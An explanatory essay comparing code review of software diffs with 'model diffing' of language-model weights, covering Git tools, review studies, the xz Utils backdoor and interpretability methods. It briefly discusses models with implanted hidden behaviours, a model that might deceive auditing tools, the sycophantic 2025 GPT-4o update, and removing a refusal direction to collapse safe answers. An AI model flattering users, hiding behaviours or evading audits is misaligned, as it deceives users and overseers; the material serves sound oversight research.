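# Reviewing software changes and reviewing changes to AI model weights

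## What makes a software change reviewable, and what changes when a model is trained?

Programmers usually change a working program a few lines at a time rather than replacing it outright. A version control system records what changed each time, who changed it, when and why. In many organisations a second programmer reads the change before it goes into the program, a practice called code review. Review is practical because the reviewer can read just the part that differs instead of the whole program, which may run to millions of lines.

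Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also come out in successive versions, and their developers want to know whether each new version is fit for release. But developers change a model by training it, which adjusts billions of numbers at once, and a list of the adjusted numbers does not show what the model will now do differently. Since about 2018, some researchers have been trying to build an equivalent for models of the programmer's list of changed lines, an effort they call model diffing. To judge what model diffing can achieve, one has to know why a list of changed lines works for software.

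### A refund limit in version control

Suppose an online shop has a program that handles refund requests. It pays requests of up to 50 dollars at once and passes larger ones to a manager. The shop decides to raise the limit to 200 dollars. A programmer, Ana, edits three lines, and the version control system compares her copy with the existing one and prints the difference:

```
refunds.py
- AUTO_LIMIT = 50
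+ AUTO_LIMIT = 200

help_page.txt
- We pay refunds of up to 50 dollars at once.
+ We pay refunds of up to 200 dollars at once.

test_refunds.py
- assert needs_manager(60)
+ assert needs_manager(210)
```

In this listing, which programmers call a diff, a minus sign marks an old line and a plus sign marks the line that replaces it. The last pair of lines belongs to a test, a short piece of code that fails if the program doesn't work as intended. This test checks that a refund just above the limit still goes to a manager.

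Ana saves the change as a commit, which records it with her name, the date and a message. Her message reads: "Raise automatic refund limit from 50 to 200 dollars. Managers approve nearly all requests in this range and customers wait two days. Requested by the head of support." Her colleague Ben reviews the commit and asks whether the fraud check still runs on the larger refunds. Ana points him to the line that calls it, and he approves the change. Ana then merges the commit, that is, adds it to the main copy of the program, which the shop's computers run.

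A three-line change is small even by the standard of Google's *Small CLs*, part of the company's public review guide (a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a proposed change). *Small CLs* says that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large. The number of files also matters, so 200 lines may be fine in one file but would usually be too much across 50. The guide says that a CL should be one self-contained change with its tests, notes that the reviewer often has no context, and allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone.

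The record is still useful after the merge. Two months later, the accounts department asks why the program paid out 180 dollars without a manager's approval. The programmer on duty knows which line sets the limit, so she runs the blame command in Git, the most widely used version control system. For every line of a file, blame shows the commit that last changed it, with the author and the date. She uses the commit to find Ana's message, and the message leads her to the head of support.

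Then the monthly refund report stops matching the bank's figures. This time nobody knows where the fault is, and programmers have merged a hundred commits since the last correct report. A programmer can use Git's bisect command to find the faulty commit. She marks the current version as bad and the last correct one as good, and Git fetches the version halfway between them. She tests that version and marks it good or bad, which rules out half of the remaining commits, and repeats the process until one is left. In the worked example in Git's documentation, about 12 commits lie between the good version and the bad one, and it takes three tests to find the faulty commit. A hundred commits need about seven tests, and a script can automate the search.

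Ana's commit turns out to be the cause. The code that writes the report, which she never touched, leaves room for only two digits in the column of automatic refunds, so the report shows a refund of 180 dollars as 18. Ben understood all three lines but missed this problem, as reviewers often do.

The shop wants its old limit back until somebody repairs the report, so Ana runs Git's revert command. This records a new commit that reverses the faulty one and keeps both in the history. The three lines go back to what they were, and the other 99 commits stay in place.

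### Four properties of a reviewable change

Ana's change was *complete*, meaning that the diff listed every difference between the two versions. This can be checked mechanically, because applying a complete diff to the old version produces the new version, character for character. RCS, an early version control system, relied on this. It stored only the differences between versions and rebuilt any past version by adding them up, as Git's *About Version Control* explains. Git instead takes a snapshot of the whole project with each commit, according to Zulip's *How Git is different*, and its diffs are comparisons of two snapshots, which are also complete.

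A reviewer can ignore the rest of a program because a diff shows every change. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, whereas a programmer approving an update reads only the 50 lines that changed. Reading only those lines is justified if the other 999,950 are unchanged and someone already had grounds to trust them.

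The change was also *readable*, meaning that a competent reviewer with access to the surrounding program could tell what it does. Readability is a matter of degree. A diff lists changes to the text, and the reviewer has to work out from them how the program's behaviour changes. In the case of the two-digit column, the report's output went wrong even though the report code hadn't changed. Readability requires that the reviewer has the means to work out such effects, but it doesn't guarantee that he will.

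The change was *attributable*, meaning that its source and reason were known. The version control system records the name and date automatically, but the reason depends on what the author writes in the commit message, so a commit that reads "fix stuff" is only weakly attributable.

Finally, the change was *separable*, meaning the shop could accept or undo it on its own. If Ana had put a new greeting and a faster search into the same commit, the revert would have removed those too. For this reason, Google's guide recommends renaming a piece of code in one change and fixing a bug in it in another. A change can also become harder to separate over time. SwitchDin's *Small PRs*, one company's adaptation of the Google guide, points out that a large change probably touches files that other people will edit before anyone thinks of undoing it, and those later edits may then have to be undone too.

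A change can have some of these properties and lack others. Release notes are readable but leave out most of what changed. A byte-by-byte comparison of two compiled programs shows every difference in the machine code that a processor runs, but hardly anyone can read it.

### The same change by fine-tuning

Now suppose the shop has replaced its program with a language model that chats with customers and decides on refunds itself. The policy is the same and so is the decision to raise the limit from 50 dollars to 200. (A prudent shop would keep a number like this in ordinary code and have the model look it up. But there is no line of code for tact, or for when to refuse a request, and developers do change those by training.)

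A language model is a neural network, a long fixed series of multiplications and additions that takes text encoded as numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has eight billion of them. Training set their values through repeated small corrections, without a programmer choosing any of them.

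Each correction starts from examples of text. The training program measures how badly the model predicts them and expresses the result as one number, the loss L. It then computes the gradient ∇L(w), which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Every weight then moves a short way in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. If one weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.2, and η is 0.01, its new value is 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498. In practice η is often a thousand times smaller, and most training programs rescale the gradient before subtracting it, but the form of the step is the same. Each step updates all eight billion weights this way, and training takes a great many steps.

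Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained this way, using a smaller or more specific dataset. The shop's staff write two thousand sample conversations in which the assistant pays refunds of up to 200 dollars immediately and passes larger ones to a manager. They train the model on these conversations for a few hundred steps and save the result. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, much like a Git snapshot. The shop has checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, and can subtract the first from the second, number by number, to get the weight delta.

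The weight delta passes the mechanical test of completeness, since adding it to the old checkpoint produces the new one, up to rounding. But the delta consists of eight billion small numbers. None of them is 50 or 200, and no particular place in the delta holds the refund limit. The shop knows who started the training run, when, and with which conversations, so it can attribute the run as a whole. No blame command could trace a single weight back to one conversation, because each conversation in the data affected nearly all of the weights. The shop can always undo the change by restoring the old checkpoint, but if the same run also taught the model a warmer tone, that is lost too.

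Bisecting still partly works for model training. If the shop saved a checkpoint every ten steps, it could use binary search to find when a bad behavior appeared. This would narrow the search to ten training steps and the conversations used in them, which is useful but much less specific than an explanation like "the report has a two-digit column".

So the shop tests the new model instead. The model grants a request for 180 dollars and refers a request for 250 to a manager. These tests don't show whether it has also become freer with discount codes or started to accept every claim of a lost parcel, and the shop will find out only if someone thinks to check. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard evaluations in general, which cover what their designers had in mind and miss unexpected changes between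 model revisions. A researcher's essay, *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs*, complains that when a new checkpoint does slightly better on a leaderboard, people in the field note the gain in accuracy and look no further.

One such shift reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it was too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Anthropic suggests that comparing the new version with the old one might have revealed the problem before release. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because the fault was a difference between two versions and OpenAI had both.

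### Where the comparison with software comes from

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks and included Chris Olah, Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Shan Carter. Olah presented the idea as an important safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

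*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by fellow researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), gave an early public description of model diffing that November. It was Hubinger's account of Olah's views, and Olah commented that it was pretty accurate. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, credits the post with introducing the phrase "model diffing". The post defines it as a systematic way of comparing models and finding what differs in terms of high-level concepts and abstractions. Hubinger thought an overseer could use it during training to follow how a model was changing and step in.

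The same post describes the auditing game, an exercise the Clarity team used to measure its progress. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to identify the change using tools that inspect the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it misclassifies. This is harder than the task facing the shop, or a company with last month's model on its servers, because the auditor has no earlier version to compare with.

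Hubinger also reports that Olah imagined fully understanding a network as a kind of reverse compilation, which would turn the weights into code that people could read, perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. Anyone who expects that much code has a strong reason to want diffs. However, the auditing plan in the post is conditional on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools, a concern that didn't arise with Ana's three lines.

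### Activations, latents and sparse autoencoders

A comparison "in terms of concepts" requires something inside the network that corresponds to a concept. Individual weights don't correspond to concepts, so most researchers look at activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed while a model runs, activations differ with every sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each layer produces a list of 2,304 activations for every token.

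The 2,304 positions do not each stand for one concept, such as refunds or anger. On the usual account, called superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has positions by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular blend of many positions. Lindsey and colleagues note that these directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. They therefore overlap, and someone who reads the raw numbers sees a mixture of concepts.

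A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to undo the mixture. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, give a compact version, in which x is the list of activations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc gives x a score for every entry in the dictionary, and b_enc and b_dec are offsets that don't depend on x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W_dec holds one direction per entry, and the second line adds up these directions, each multiplied by its score, to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Galichin and colleagues used dictionaries of 65,536 entries and set k to 100, so all but 100 scores are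 zero for any given token.

An entry in such a dictionary is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and a researcher can often name one, such as "Python programming", by collecting the passages on which it is strongest. The name is a guess, so researchers check it by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing the latent while the model runs and watching the output. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a latent they had labelled as copyright refusal, the model began to treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as protected text.

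Latents might give the shop a diff with words in it, such as "the latent for granting a request is now stronger when a customer mentions a refund". This would be far more readable than the weight delta but, unlike the weight delta, it would be incomplete. The sum x̂ only approximates x, so the diff would omit whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

### The hope for a small difference

In a 2024 note presented as preliminary work, Lindsey and colleagues proposed that one might review a model's safety by how it has changed from a predecessor already in use, much as programmers review software by its successive diffs. They introduced a tool for this, the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. They were most interested in comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Companies fine-tune nearly every model they sell, and in many theoretical arguments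 about dangerous AI, the danger arises at that stage, especially when it uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its behaviour.

Since then the term has spread in two senses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines model diffing narrowly, as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. The broad sense covers any method that looks for differences between two models. Kempf and colleagues, for example, include methods that look only at what the models write. The field remains small, with 10 to 30 full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Model diffing*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research.

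All of them rely to some degree on the hope, expressed by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024, that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes "amidst a background of mostly unchanged structure". If so, a reviewer who trusts the old model has only a little to read. The survey entry's reason is that most parameters don't change, which is loose at best, since the update rule moves every weight whose gradient isn't zero. The hope is better stated in terms of concepts and behaviour, because many weights may shift slightly while the model keeps using nearly all of its concepts as before.

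There is evidence that the weight changes behind a behaviour can be concentrated. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) took models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and reduced each matrix of weight differences to its dominant singular direction, roughly the single strongest pattern in it. Those directions were enough to isolate the behaviour. However, the by-products of an ordinary update are probably less concentrated than a behaviour implanted on purpose.

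Galichin and colleagues found that a model can use different features after fine-tuning even when the old feature dictionary still fits it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn these dictionaries, on six base models (models before the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots) and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was only 7 to 9 percent worse. But on the tokens where the base and chat activations clearly diverged, roughly 13 to 17 percent of the total depending on the layer, the two versions shared only between a tenth and a half of their active latents (dictionary entries).

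Refusal of harmful requests shows how this can matter for safety. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 latents that respond most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five were on both lists. They combined the chat model's 64 into a single direction, and when they removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing the direction built from the base model's 64 left about 70 percent of the answers safe. A dictionary trained on the base model describes everything in the base model's terms, so the experiment can't rule out that fine-tuning added new concepts too. Still, every latent behind the drop to 10 percent was already in the base model's dictionary, so a reviewer who asked only for concepts that fine-tuning had added would have missed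 them all.

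## How much does code review catch?

Ben read Ana's three lines, understood them and approved a change that broke the monthly report. If his miss is typical, model auditors have a lower bar to meet than code review's reputation suggests. Nobody knows what share of bugs a working team's reviewers catch, because nobody has a list of the bugs they miss. Researchers have instead studied what reviewers write, how long they take and what they hope to find.

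### What reviewers expect and what they find

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason to review for 44 percent of the programmers and the same share of the managers. But only 14 percent of the comments were about a defect. Twice as many suggested improvements that did not affect correctness, such as deleting unused code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, and only five concerned security.

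The programmers may have submitted code with few defects. Bacchelli and Bird doubt this, because some of their interviewees complained of reviewers who commented on formatting and missed real mistakes. They think the main obstacle is understanding the change. The programmers rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding, and 91 percent said they need longer for files they don't know. One wrote that a reviewer facing a small, unfamiliar change often has to read much more code than the change itself. This reduces the amount of reading a diff saves. Someone who approves 50 changed lines in a program of a million can skip most of the other lines, but has to work out which ones to read.

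*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and most changes drew no comment apart from the approval. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish. In an earlier comparison, approval took 15 to 20 hours at three Microsoft projects.

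One of Google's first employees told the researchers that the company introduced code review chiefly to make programmers write code that others could understand. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. The researchers also asked 44 engineers about a change each had recently submitted. All 44 considered review at Google valuable in general, but only two said that the comments had found a bug. Even that rate may justify the effort, because across Google's 20,000 changes per working day it would mean about 900 bugs found a day, although 44 answers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

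### Changes that mislead a careful reader

Ben missed a distant effect in a three-line change, and larger changes are harder to review well. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew. In their own logs, the average number of comments peaked at 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines.

Some of what reaches users' computers never appears in a diff. A well-known example is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. This one let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

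The attacker was one of the project's maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparations to October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. Meanwhile, several accounts, probably fake, wrote to the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to complain about delays and urge him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly.

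In February 2024 Jia Tan added most of the backdoor to the public repository, inside a few compressed files disguised as test data. A compression library needs such files, and a note in the repository, written before Jia Tan's involvement, explained that many of them had no source code other than the files themselves. Anyone could see that the files had been added under Jia Tan's name, but not what was in them. The one clue was that no test in the new version used them, as Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024).

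The script that unpacked and activated this code wasn't in the repository, so a reviewer who read every commit in full would never have seen it. Jia Tan put the script only in the release package, the archive from which Linux distributions build their own copies. Release packages normally differ from the repository because the tools that prepare them add files of their own (Przymus and Durieux, 2025, *Wolves in the Repository*), so one more added file attracted no suspicion.

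Jia Tan also sabotaged a build file in plain view. In the email thread that followed Freund's message, sjw (2024) pointed to a stray full stop on line 1004 of the file. That part of the file checks whether a computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, by trying to compile a test program. The full stop made the test program invalid, so the check always failed and the build left Landlock out. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says that Collin committed the change and suggests that he probably missed the typo.

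Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by investigating slow logins, not by reading commits. He noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release, when few distributions had adopted the new version outside their pre-release editions. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck. Earlier that month Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, had detected a fault at the point where the backdoor began. Jia Tan responded with a fix that did nothing and then with a revised backdoor that avoided the error.

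Specialists disagree about whether better practice would have caught the attack. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) called it nearly impossible to detect. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues for a mechanical check. If a build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it from the public source and get the same bytes, so a mismatch reveals anything added along the way. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* makes a similar case for release packages, since comparing them with the repository by hand is hard and boring, and people's time is better spent on the source itself. Such a check would have exposed the hidden script but not the test files or the full stop, which were in the repository.

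### When AI writes the changes

Collin was an unpaid volunteer with more email than he could answer. Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit whole changes, can similarly leave even a well-staffed team with more changes than it can review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. For 61 percent of them there was no recorded review. AI systems alone reviewed another 23 percent, and a human visibly took part in the remaining 16 percent. These figures look alarming until one compares them with changes written by people. Duma and colleagues did so for projects that had both kinds:

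| | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number compared | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Share of human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes, and about seven in ten of the human-written changes showed no sign of human review either, though a maintainer may read a change and approve it without leaving a comment. The two groups differed more clearly in what people wrote. A quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, for instance to fix a failing check.

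Other results depend on what counts as review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the usual level for human-written changes. But for 40.1 percent of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

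Studies also disagree about how much discussion AI-generated changes attract. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion than for human-written changes, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) reports more comments for four of the five agents it covers. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Comments that only give an agent instructions may explain part of the disagreement.

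Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes during seven months of 2025. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth to the last. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the rise in approvals persists after allowing for the date and the size of the change. Reviewers may be getting careless as their backlog grows, but approvals would also rise if the agents were improving. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule that out.

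### Review at 45 times the volume

Anthropic is an extreme case of a company using AI to write its code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports on the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per person per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic does not define a "contribution", so it's hard to tell how many separate changes this amounts to.

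Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review in 2016. If that time grew in step with the increase in code, it would reach roughly 144 of the 168 hours in a week. Anthropic's engineers in 2024 may have worked quite differently, but even one hour of review a week would have become 45. Either people now read a much smaller share of the code or they read it much faster.

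The usual reply is that people no longer need to read all of the code, because automated tools check part of it. When Sadowski and colleagues studied Google, its review system already ran the relevant tests before a change went in, and 110 automatic analysers looked for known kinds of mistake. Many programming languages also have types, which state what kind of value each variable holds, so that the computer can reject a program that tries to add a date to a price. These checks are as thorough on the thousandth change of the day as on the first. AI systems can also review code, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* lists this among Claude's jobs at Anthropic, along with automating safety audits.

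*Broken by Default* (2026) tested how well models review their own code. The researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models flagged 70 of them, or 79 percent, so a separate review is worth having even when the author and reviewer are the same model. But all 89 pieces were vulnerable, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms. The request also told the models what kind of fault to look for, which a reviewer may not know in an ordinary code review.

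Tests share this weakness, and Ana's tests had nothing to do with the report. Tests and types also can't settle whether the shop should pay out 200 dollars without asking a manager. When there are many changes, people therefore have to put more of their effort into deciding which changes to ask for, which checks a change must pass and which few changes to read in full. Agarwal and colleagues reached a compatible view from 3,100 articles and forum threads, mostly by working programmers. They propose, as a theory still to be tested, that whether software gets better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review, rather than on AI itself.

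### What a diff guarantees

A diff guarantees only one of the four properties of a reviewable change, completeness, and only for the files under version control. It helps with readability, but a reviewer would not have learned what was in the xz test files from a list of changed bytes.

Git also helps with attribution. After Collin had repaired the check, Velvindron (2024) used Git's blame command to trace the stray full stop to a commit by Jia Tan. But Git stores whatever name and reason the author supplies. "Jia Tan" was a pseudonym, and the reason given for replacing the test files in March, that a fixed random seed would make them easier to reproduce, was a cover story. According to Tukaani, the xz project's site, the commits weren't signed, so there was no cryptographic proof of who had made them.

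A programmer can revert a bad commit on its own only after identifying it. When Freund reported the backdoor, Debian went back to xz version 5.4.5, which removed the harmless changes made since then along with the backdoor. Tukaani later published a commit-by-commit review of the project's history to determine which changes were safe to keep.

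## Why is a list of changed weights not a readable diff?

The shop's weight delta is complete, but a reviewer can't tell from its eight billion entries that the refund limit went up. Size is only part of the problem, and much of the rest appears even in a model with two weights.

### One training step on two weights

Suppose a model has weights w = (1.0, −0.5). It multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input and adds the results, so for the input (2, 1) it predicts 2 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. The correct answer, or target, is 2. The loss is half the squared error, ½(prediction − target)² = ½(1.5 − 2)² = 0.125.

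The gradient of this loss is the error times the input, (1.5 − 2) × (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step is:

w_new = (1.0, −0.5) − 0.1 × (−1, −0.5) = (1.1, −0.45)

The weight delta is therefore (0.1, 0.05). It raises the prediction for (2, 1) from 1.5 to 1.75, halfway to the target. It also raises the prediction for (1, −1), which isn't in the training data, from 1.5 to 1.55.

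The size of this side effect on any other input x′ is:

change in prediction for x′ = η × (target − prediction for x) × (x · x′)

The dot product x · x′ multiplies the two inputs number by number and adds the results, so it measures how much they overlap. For (2, 1) and (1, −1) it is 2 − 1 = 1, and the prediction changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. Only inputs with an overlap of zero, such as (1, −2), keep their old prediction.

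A language model behaves in much the same way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives the corresponding formula for one small training step:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log probability of the token y after the text x′. G is the error on the training example, and A converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log probability. K takes the place of the dot product and compares how the scores for the two texts respond to small changes in the weights. It is large when both depend on the same weights in the same way. Most pairs of texts overlap at least a little, so a training conversation about refunds also slightly shifts the answers about lost parcels.

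According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), the relative influence of one text on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. A reviewer could therefore estimate how a training example will affect the model's response to a particular prompt. But he has to think of the prompt first, the same weakness the shop's tests had.

The side effects can be large. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on facts about places and then tested them on other facts. After training on 1,920 facts it could already recall well, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 93 percent of the questions about other facts of this kind. After training on 1,920 facts it could not previously recall, it correctly answered only 83 percent.

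### What makes the small delta readable

With two weights, a person can read the delta if the inputs have names. Suppose the model scores customers by how far their spending and number of complaints are above average. The delta then means that each extra unit of spending adds 1.1 to the score instead of 1.0, and each extra complaint subtracts 0.45 instead of 0.5, which fully describes the new behaviour.

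This reading works because the weights act directly on named quantities and the result is the model's output. In a language model, most weights multiply unnamed activations, and the result passes through many more steps before it affects a word. Some of these steps are nonlinear, so the effect of a changed weight depends on the rest of the text.

Even the small delta doesn't show where it came from. The input (1, 0.5) with a target of 1.75 would have produced the same (0.1, 0.05). Training programs also combine the gradients of many examples before each step. Suppose the program adds a second example, the input (1, −1) with a target of 2. On its own, this example would change the weights by (0.05, −0.05), so the two together change them by (0.15, 0). The combined delta shows no change to the second weight, although each example alone would have changed it.

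If the program uses the two examples one after the other, the second contributes (0.045, −0.045), because the first has already reduced the second's error from 0.5 to 0.45. Each example's contribution therefore depends on the examples before it, and nobody can pick out one conversation's share of the delta afterwards.

The largest entries in a delta may not be the most important ones. Ye and colleagues reset the most-changed weights to their old values. They could reverse up to 90 percent of the updates without harming the model's answers to factual questions, and in some cases accuracy improved by more than 10 percent. Those updates may have mattered for something outside the test, but a reviewer who started with the largest changes could still spend a long time on ones that the task didn't need.

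### One weight, several concepts

Individual weights are even harder to interpret when a network stores more concepts than it has positions, which is called superposition. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two positions, as directions 120 degrees apart: refunds are (1, 0), parcels are (−0.5, 0.87) and discounts are (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the network multiplies the value in each position by a weight and adds the results. If fine-tuning raises the weight on the first position by 0.1, the response to refunds goes up by 0.1, and the responses to parcels and discounts each go down by 0.05.

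No other change to these two weights would affect refunds alone, because it would have to be at right angles to both the parcel and discount directions. In two dimensions, only a change of zero meets that condition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network can tolerate such interference if few concepts are active at once and small errors do little harm, but frequent or safety-critical concepts may need directions with less interference. If so, the changes that matter most for safety might also be easier to read, but that is speculation.

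The same work gives the example of a single neuron, one position in a layer, that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such neurons are widespread. They are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem because, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they also arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept, for instance when the concepts are at right angles to one another but don't line up with individual neurons. The best direct evidence comes from toy networks, which, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), show that superposition occurs in at least some situations. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a delta, because a weight attached to such a neuron serves several concepts either way.

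### A large delta with no effect

A delta can also be large when the behaviour hasn't changed. For example, a network might have one input and two hidden units, the intermediate positions between input and output. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The first unit has an input weight of 4 and an output weight of 2, and the second has an input weight of −1 and an output weight of 3. For an input of 1, the units produce 4 and 0, and the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 8. For an input of −1, they produce 0 and 1, and the output is 3.

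Swapping the two units, together with their weights, changes the input weights from (4, −1) to (−1, 4) and the output weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2). Every weight is different, and the delta is (−5, 5) for the inputs and (1, −1) for the outputs. But the network adds the same two products in a different order, so its output is the same for every input. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and layers in language models have thousands of units.

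This property, called permutation symmetry, is a smaller obstacle in practice than superposition. A short fine-tuning run moves each weight only slightly and is unlikely to swap two units. The symmetry matters more when the models being compared started from different random weights, or when someone reorders the units to hide a small edit among many changed weights. A text diff has a similar weakness, since moving a function to another file produces many changed lines and no new behaviour. But a programmer can recognise the moved function by reading it.

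### Version control for models

Many developers keep model weights under version control. Git LFS, a common Git extension for large files, shows only whether two checkpoints differ. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) presents an extension that divides a checkpoint into parameter groups, such as single weight matrices, and stores new values only for the groups that changed. Its diff lists the added, modified and removed groups.

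For the shop's model, a line of this diff might show that a certain matrix in layer 14 has changed. Ben could use the list to check a claim such as "we trained only the last two layers" and to spot a change to a matrix that should have stayed frozen. But he wouldn't learn what layer 14 now does differently. A programmer chose the name `refunds.py` to describe the file's contents, whereas "layer 14" is only a position. Ben also can't assume that the unchanged layers behave as before, since the changed layers may pass them different activations. And after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the list includes practically every matrix.

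Git-Theta treats two groups as the same if their values are extremely close, because different machines round numbers differently. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a difference too small for Git-Theta to report could still affect the model's predictions. They consider this intractable to check, since it could require running the model on the whole range of data it might be given. They plan to support more sophisticated merging and cite Git Re-Basin, a method that accounts for reordered hidden units.

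*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) keeps a family tree that links each model to the models it derives from and to its own earlier versions. Users can attach a creation function, a program that rebuilds a model from its parent, for example by repeating the fine-tuning on the same data. If the parent changes, MGit can run these functions to update the models derived from it. Users can also attach tests and run them across versions, including by binary search, as Git's bisect command does.

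MGit thus helps with attribution and with finding the version where a fault appeared. To save space, it can store a rounded delta instead of the exact one if the model's test accuracy stays within a limit the user sets. A change in behaviour outside those tests could then go unnoticed.

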